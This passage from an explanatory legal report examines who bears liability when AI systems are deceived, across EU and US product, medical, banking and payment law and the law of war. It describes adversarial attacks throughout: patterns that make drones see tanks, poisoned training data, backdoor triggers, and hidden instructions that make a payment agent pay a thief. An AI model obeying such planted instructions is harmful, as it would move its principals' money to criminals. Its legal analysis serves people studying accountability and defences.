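Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of hardware and software sold in Europe. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month.

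Medical devices are exempt because they have their own regulations, which give manufacturers up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, or 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly become seriously worse. The maker of an ordinary smartwatch may therefore have to send a warning about an exploited flaw within a day, while the maker of a cancer-screening tool can take two weeks. Hospitals could keep relying on the tool in the meantime.

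Banks often build their own models and do not sell them, so the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover those models either. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required EU financial companies to report major computer incidents. They must send the first notice within 24 hours of discovering the incident. These reports go to the authorities, and a borrower who was refused a loan would not normally see them.

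### The dispute over AI liability

The European Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Victims would still have had to prove fault, as they ordinarily do, but the directive would have made this easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a proven fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The directive could also have helped people claim against deployers and, where national law allowed, for financial losses and discrimination. These are the main claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

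On 22 October 2026, Members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported it, but national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He said the AI Act and the revised product liability rules already covered some of the same issues. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari thought the AI Act was already a full rulebook and objected to calls for more regulation. Henna Virkkunen, who runs the Commission's technology policy, had also said the Act was enough to deal with AI agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced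 AI?*).

The new directive already treats an AI system that injures someone much like a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house, for which the manufacturer has to pay. This weakens the comparison that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, drew between the two. Her argument is stronger for harm that a model causes during testing, because a developer is not liable under the directive if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Even if it had, a company whose computers the model broke into could not claim under the directive.

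The AI Act does not resolve the main objection to withdrawing the AI Liability Directive. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, told Tech Policy Press that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims, and that the withdrawal leaves people with the difficulty of proving fault and causation. The presumptions in the Product Liability Directive remove much of that difficulty for patients, but not for a borrower denied credit because of a poisoned model.

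### American rules for medical devices

In the United States, Congress added section 524B to the main law on food, drugs and medical devices at the end of 2022. It applies to "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A manufacturer seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 29 March 2023 has had to:

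- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and issue updates, as soon as possible if a critical flaw could cause uncontrolled risks
- provide a list of the device's software components, including open-source ones.

The component list would help a hospital find out whether its tool contained a malicious package like the one attackers disguised as part of PyTorch. It would not reveal poisoned training data, because the law requires it to list software, not data.

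The FDA explains how to meet these requirements in guidance, which it reissued in June 2025 and revised in February 2026 to match its updated rules on quality management. It asks manufacturers to model likely threats and test the device against them, but the guidance is mostly about conventional security. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance for devices containing AI is more specific, and lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to consider. Manufacturers do not have to follow guidance, but those that ignore it risk a slower review.

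Section 524B does not apply to a device that the FDA authorised before the law took effect, unless the manufacturer changes it enough to need a new review. Congress also excluded from the definition of a device certain software that advises clinicians, provided that the clinician can check the basis for the advice and the software does not analyse medical images. A model that analyses scans or surgical video is therefore a device. An assistant that summarises written records for a doctor may escape FDA review, even though false notes in those records can make its summaries wrong.

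### Malpractice and product claims

Injured patients cannot sue under Section 524B, so they have to use state law, usually by claiming that a doctor or hospital was negligent or that a product was defective. No published American ruling appears to address a patient injured because someone deliberately fooled a medical model, so courts would have to reason from other cases.

A doctor commits malpractice by failing to take the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have taken. A doctor fooled by an attack could cite the experiment in which a hostile chatbot misled expert physicians, and argue that the attack would have fooled a competent colleague too. The argument would be much weaker if the original scan was available and the doctor never looked at it. In many states a hospital can also be liable for its own failure to maintain safe equipment, which could include ignoring a security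 update.

One of several obstacles to claims against the developer is that American courts have not agreed on whether software is a product. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under that state's law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims against Character.AI after her son's suicide over defects in its chatbot app, but not over the ideas the app expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed that decision.

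FDA approval can also block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices take an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) leaves most claims over those devices open, so patients may have fewer rights against the maker of a device that was reviewed more thoroughly.

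A vulnerability alone is unlikely to be enough for a lawsuit to succeed. Car owners sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors because hackers could in theory take control of their vehicles. In 2017, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, partly because nobody had hacked one of the cars outside a controlled setting. A hospital patient who learned that an AI tool could be fooled would probably have the same problem until somebody was hurt.

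### What regulators expect of banks

From 2011, American regulators expected banks to have someone independent of a model's builders test it, question its assumptions and keep checking it in use. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible version, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators considered too new and fast-changing.

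A large bank should therefore still validate its credit-scoring model and its fraud detector, and a careful validator would include attacks in the tests. The guidance does not cover an agent that reads invoices and pays them. Banks still have a general duty to operate safely, and under guidance from 2023 they remain responsible for activities they hand to a supplier. They must also report a serious computer-security incident to their regulator within 36 hours.

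None of this compensates a borrower, but lenders do have to give people the specific reasons for a refusal, which can expose a false record. If the stated reason is missed payments and the applicant never missed one, she can dispute the entry with the credit bureau. An attack on the model itself would be harder to notice, because the stated reasons might be true but weighted too heavily. A lender trying to recover its losses from the developer would mostly have to rely on its contract, because American negligence law seldom covers purely financial harm.

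### Who bears an unauthorised payment?

American consumers have strong protection when a thief makes a payment from their account. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, a customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500. If she doesn't report the problem within 60 days of receiving her statement, her liability has no limit for later transfers that reporting in time would have prevented. The bank must prove that a disputed payment was authorised, and a contract cannot take these rights away. A separate rule limits her liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50.

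If a criminal fools a bank's face check or fraud detector, the bank will usually bear the loss. This gives it a reason to make the model harder to fool, which the British banks that Anderson and Moore described lacked. The customer generally loses this protection if the criminal persuades her to send the money herself, for example with a deepfake of her son's voice, because she authorised the payment.

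An AI agent fits neither case well. Regulation E does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave her card or password to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Banks can argue that this rule covers a customer who gives an agent her password, and the bank terms described earlier are based on that view. But if a hidden instruction makes the agent pay a thief, the customer can argue that the thief initiated the payment and that she never gave him her card or password. It is also unclear whether software counts as a "person" under the rule. No ruling appears to settle the question.

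Businesses have less protection. Under rules that every state has adopted, a company usually bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer if its bank used a commercially reasonable security procedure and followed it in good faith. Two appeals court rulings show that the outcome depends heavily on the facts.

In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used a Maine building company's login details to withdraw $588,851 over about a week. The bank's software had given the payments unusually high risk scores, but nobody at the bank acted on them or told the customer. The court held that the bank's security was not commercially reasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves sent $440,000 from a Missouri company's account to Cyprus. The company bore the loss because it had refused the bank's offer of a system in which two employees had to approve each transfer.

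If the lender whose agent paid $4 million to a thief had turned down payment limits offered by its bank, it would probably be in the same position as Choice Escrow. If the bank's detector had flagged the payment and nobody had checked it, the lender could cite *Patco*, but it would first have to deal with the fact that its own agent had placed the order using a genuine login.

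## Who answers when a deceived military system kills civilians?

When a deceived weapon kills civilians, somebody may have broken the law, but the families can seldom get a court to order compensation. Suppose an army sends drones into a town to find and destroy enemy tanks without a person approving each strike. In several courtyards, the defenders have laid patterned sheets that the drones' software mistakes for tanks, though a person would see only sheets. One drone strikes a courtyard and kills 12 people in the flats around it. The army blames the defenders for choosing the target, and the defenders reply that they did not fire.

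### The rules for both sides

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The principle of distinction requires each side to tell civilians from fighters and aim only at military targets. The principle of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military advantage. In the example, the commander would be weighing the residents' lives against the advantage of destroying a tank that does not exist.

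Article 57 of the protocol also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, including checking what the target is. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) points out that what is feasible depends on the tools available, so an army that can authenticate images may have to do so. The standard is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time, and the law sets no required percentage of certainty. If a second drone with a thermal camera could have shown that the "tank" had no warm engine, the army should probably have sent one.

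Defenders must also take constant care to spare civilians and, as far as feasible, protect those under their control from the effects of attacks. They may still use ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages.

Perfidy, by contrast, means inviting an enemy to believe that the law requires them to protect someone, with the intention of betraying that trust (Velenczei, *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, 2025). Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. The protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) explains that certain symbols are protected from misuse because unlimited deception would make everyone a potential threat. A soldier who has been shot at from a fake ambulance may fire on the next real one.

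### When a trick becomes an attack

The law of war defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the enemy, whether in offence or defence. A patterned sheet is not violent, but lawyers increasingly treat a computer operation as an attack if its effects are violent. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) extends this reasoning to patterns and poisoned data. If using the sheets counts as an attack, the defenders take on an attacker's duties to check targets and to weigh and reduce harm to civilians. Otherwise, those duties stay with the army that deployed the drones.

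Kwik proposes deciding this by what harm the author of the trick intended or could foresee.

| Author's aim | Example | Is it an attack by the author? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the weapon on its owner's forces | Drones mistake their own army's tanks for the enemy's | Yes |
| Turn the weapon on civilians | Sentry guns mistake shoppers for fighters | Yes |
| Waste the weapon's shots on anything else | Drones see tanks in empty courtyards | Yes, if death, injury or damage is foreseeable |
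| Hide the author's own forces | Drones overlook soldiers in patterned uniforms | Usually not |
| Make the weapon less accurate in general | Someone corrupts its training data | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

The second row comes from a fictional case in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). A vendor at a market in an occupied town hands out toy turtles, and the occupying army's sentry guns mistake them for rifles and kill dozens of people. The army's enemy had planned this to discredit the guns. Kwik argues that handing out the turtles was itself an attack on civilians. The idea came from a real experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle.

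Kwik's test goes further than the *Oslo Manual* (2020), a set of rules written by legal experts that lacks the force of a treaty. Under the manual, a hacker who takes over a weapon is responsible for its use. Someone who only interferes with a weapon takes on an attacker's duties if they choose its target, or intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they merely foresee that it will become indiscriminate, those duties stay with the weapon's owner. Kwik would transfer those duties to the person who interfered in that case too, because even a careful army may be unable to detect the pattern before people die.

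The sheets mark particular courtyards, so the defenders might be responsible under either approach. The two approaches would differ more clearly if the defenders used a signal that made the drones falsely detect tanks all over town.

Another lawyer, William Boothby, compares some countermeasures to a "parry", which turns a blow aside without choosing where it lands. He would leave the attacker's duties with the weapon's owner. A case from the Second World War shows the appeal of this view. Britain sent Germany false reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods instead of its intended targets. Kwik classes this with tricks meant to waste an enemy's shots. His test could therefore make Britain legally the attacker of its own people, although Germany launched the bombs. That sounds odd, but it seems reasonable to expect officials who knew where the bombs would fall to consider the harm,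 because they were helping to decide who would die.

Timing also matters, because someone who poisons a model a month before its owner uses it may not know where the system will fire. An attacker who plants a backdoor has much more control, since they can choose when to show the trigger. Drone swarms are harder to judge, because their behaviour emerges from many small interactions and neither side may be able to predict what a false message will do.

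The test should also include what a reasonable team would have foreseen. Otherwise teams could avoid responsibility by staying ignorant, just as developers could if they were excused for never testing their products.

Intent is hard to prove. Kwik suggests inferring it from how the trick works, since someone who triggers a backdoor at a chosen moment probably wanted the result. But the weapon's owner usually holds the records and has an interest in blaming the enemy.

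The defenders' responsibility does not excuse the army that deployed the drones. One side's breach does not release the other from its duties, so the army must still monitor its drones, make them resistant to deception and step in when they endanger civilians. Kwik limits these duties to tricks the army could foresee and identify. If the army knowingly launched badly poisoned drones, it could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack.

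### A tank, an ambulance and a school

A pattern that hides a tank from a drone, like the stripes on the trucks in Ukraine, is a modern form of camouflage and normally lawful. If the drone overlooks the tank and hits a bus instead, the army that launched it would usually be responsible, unless whoever made the pattern could foresee that the drone would hit civilians instead. Some lawyers might call the pattern an attack because it weakens the enemy's forces. Kwik thinks that classification would make little practical difference, because hiding a tank adds little risk to civilians.

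Suppose instead that the pattern makes an armoured vehicle look like an ambulance to the drone. The drone holds its fire, and soldiers in the vehicle then shoot at the drone's owners. If an operator had seen the label "ambulance" and called off the strike, the soldiers would have deceived a person, and the case for calling this perfidy would be strong. If the drone acted alone, Kwik prefers the view that this is not perfidy, because only a human can be deceived in the legal sense.

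The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* defines perfidy more broadly. Its definition covers a system that deliberately simulates protected status to make an opposing system hold back, as the law requires, and to exploit that restraint in an attack. This fits the purpose of the rule better, because people programmed the drone to spare ambulances to comply with the law, and the soldiers exploited that decision. An army that discovers the trick may make its drones less likely to spare ambulances, which would endanger real crews and patients.

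It could still be hard to prove that the soldiers meant to abuse an ambulance's protection. They may know only that the drones ignore vehicles with the pattern, because they cannot see how the software labels those vehicles. A similar question is whether making the software detect dozens of nonexistent civilians around a tank counts as human shielding, the use of civilians to deter an attack. Kwik is inclined to say it does not, since no real civilian is in danger.

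A pattern that makes a school look like a barracks is much harder to justify. If the defenders want the drone to kill children, they are attacking civilians and may be guilty of a war crime. If they only want it to waste a missile but know that children are inside, they can foresee the deaths and are responsible under Kwik's test. The army using the drone may also be responsible, particularly if the school was on its maps and nobody checked them.

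The defenders could also plant false reports about the school for a planning model to read. An officer would then make the final decision, so responsibility would depend partly on whether it was reasonable for the officer to rely on the model and whether the defenders could foresee that the officer would do so.

### What a state is responsible for

Under the general rules of international law, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it even if they disobey orders. If the soldiers who laid the sheets broke the law, their state is responsible, and the state that launched the drones is responsible for any breaches of its own.

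*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) tests these rules on a hypothetical case. Villagers carrying machetes flee from an armed group towards a military base at night, and the base's automated defences identify them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check and approves the attack after they wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without confirmation.

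In the second version, the state is responsible because its commander used a system that fired before anyone had done everything feasible to verify the target. In the first, the commander may have taken every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake. Pacholska considers it defensible to say that the state then broke no rule, although some scholars think any attack directed at civilians breaches the principle of distinction. In 2005, the commission that settled claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found that the evidence did not show unlawful conduct.

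This matters for deception because an effective adversarial pattern makes an honest and reasonable mistake more likely. If whoever made the pattern could not foresee the deaths either, perhaps no one has committed a breach. Pacholska therefore attributes the responsibility gap that Matthias described to the existing law on mistakes. False information from human sentries would leave the same gap.

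Looking at earlier decisions could narrow the gap in responsibility. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that an operator with seconds to react may have no real influence on what happens. The conduct of the officials who bought the system and the commanders who decided where to use it may matter more. States also have a duty to check whether a new weapon, including one bought from a company, can comply with the law, and wilful blindness is no excuse. A state could therefore be in breach because it never tested its drones against well-known adversarial patterns, even if the officer who launched them made a reasonable mistake.

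Boutin and Pacholska disagree about some of the theory. Boutin looks for a causal link between a person's conduct and the breach, while Pacholska argues that the general rules do not require one. Pacholska also suggests treating any future fully autonomous weapon as an agent of the state. Boutin worries that this could encourage people to treat machines as responsible for their own actions.

Strict liability, which Boutin raises as an option, would remove the problem of reasonable mistakes, but states would have to agree to new rules.

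### Convicting a person

An officer who honestly believed the target was a tank is hard to convict, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires a guilty state of mind. In 2009, a German colonel in Afghanistan, Georg Klein, called in an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. An informant had said only insurgents were there, but the strike killed dozens of civilians. German prosecutors dropped the case because they concluded that Klein had not known civilians were present. A false report from a deceived model could give an officer much the same defence.

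Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is of little use to prosecutors if the subordinate was deceived and committed no crime, and a drone cannot commit one. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal, for example because the commander sent drones into a crowded town knowing that they often mistook civilians for fighters. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

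Pacholska points out that it might also be unfair to punish a commander for using a complex weapon that had passed its legal review and worked in similar conditions. Someone who deliberately redirected fire onto a school would be easier to convict, but only if investigators could identify and catch them.

### Human control when someone is deceiving the machine

Many governments and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that adversarial attacks change what this control must involve. A person can act as a fail-safe because they would still recognise a school bus in an image that had been slightly altered to make software classify it as an ostrich.

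This works only if the person sees the bus. An operator who receives a map with the word "tank" on it has no independent evidence, and neither does one who relies on the model's explanation. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which software still correctly identified a truck after the picture was slightly altered, but its explanation was based entirely on the cloudy sky behind the truck. An operator who asked why a weapon had selected a target could get an equally useless answer.

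The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Amoroso and colleagues point out that a weapon could meet this standard in testing but become unpredictable when an enemy attacks it. They therefore want the rules on human control to include protection against such attacks. They also support a "glass box" that would securely record how operators were involved in each use of force, so that an international body could examine the evidence.

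Even with these safeguards, an officer may follow bad advice, as the physicians who used the hostile chatbot did. This is especially likely when the officer has only seconds to decide. In such cases, commanders have to exercise control earlier, when they decide whether to use the weapon near civilians at all.

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and limits on where and for how long a weapon operates. It also says that responsibility cannot pass to machines and that states must investigate incidents that may involve violations. The draft does not mention deliberate deception, although its call for realistic testing could include testing for it. It covers weapons that identify, select and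 engage targets without human intervention, so it would not cover a planning system such as Maven when an officer decides to strike.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) urged the group of governmental experts to restore a passage it had removed, which asked states to keep these weapons' effects predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability matters particularly after a deception, because investigators need to know whether an adversarial pattern, poisoned data or an ordinary error caused the deaths.

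At a UN arms conference on 21 November 2026, states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide later whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but the conference could act only by consensus.

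### The companies that supply the systems

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them, so its security duty does not cover the developer of a targeting model. A version sold for civilian use can come under the Act. The Product Liability Directive has no equivalent exemption, but it would rarely help someone injured in a war outside the EU, because courts usually apply the law of the place where the injury happened.

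American law gives military suppliers a defence that ordinary manufacturers lack. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine who drowned after a helicopter crash sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

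These conditions are hard to apply to a model that learned its weakness in training. A developer could argue that the Pentagon approved the training data and the accuracy target. An injured person could reply that no official specified that the model should classify a patterned sheet as a tank. The duty to warn is clearer. A developer that hid a failed security test could lose the defence.

The Supreme Court limited this protection in April 2026, in a case described in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). A suicide bomber had wounded Winston Hencely, a soldier, on an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for the contractor Fluor, which had allegedly failed to supervise him as the military required. The court ruled six to three that Hencely's claim could proceed, because a contractor is protected only when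 its conduct can reasonably be considered the government's own.

A developer that skipped the security tests its contract required could therefore be easier to sue, while one that set a drone's firing threshold where the Air Force ordered would have a much better defence. The dissenting judges feared that such lawsuits would expose sensitive documents and lead courts to second-guess combat decisions. Congress could still pass a law giving contractors more protection.

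In June 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said AI companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about their models, as Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. He was discussing the danger that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos as cyber weapons. His remarks do not help victims of a deceived military system, because they create no legal duty and he did not propose that a company should pay when an enemy deceives a model the Pentagon has bought.

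### What victims can claim

In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and the makers of Aegis, the ship's computerised defence system, but a federal appeals court dismissed their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The court relied on a rule that bars claims against the government for harm arising from combat, and extended it to the companies. The *Hencely* ruling may make it easier to bring such a claim against a company that departed from its instructions, but the government remains protected.

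In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the relatives $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability, to settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. The settlement took almost eight years and depended on Iran's willingness to bring the case.

Additional Protocol I requires a state that violates its rules to pay compensation where appropriate, but courts have generally not let individual victims enforce this. After the strike that Klein ordered, relatives of people killed in it sued Germany, and the country's highest civil court rejected their claims in 2016. Germany had already voluntarily paid affected families $5,000 each.

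The United States also makes voluntary payments, known as *ex gratia* payments, without accepting liability. A family does not have to prove that a model failed or that anyone was negligent to receive one, but it has no right to payment. Congress authorised up to $3 million for such payments in 2020, and the Pentagon made none that year.

Ukrainians may also be able to seek compensation through a register created through the Council of Europe, which has collected claims against Russia since 2024, although recording a claim does not guarantee payment. If a Russian adversarial pattern made a Ukrainian drone hit a Ukrainian bus, a claim against Russia could depend on whether the pattern was a lawful ruse or an attack by Russia. The victims' families would also need evidence of what had fooled the drone, which Ukraine's own army would probably hold.
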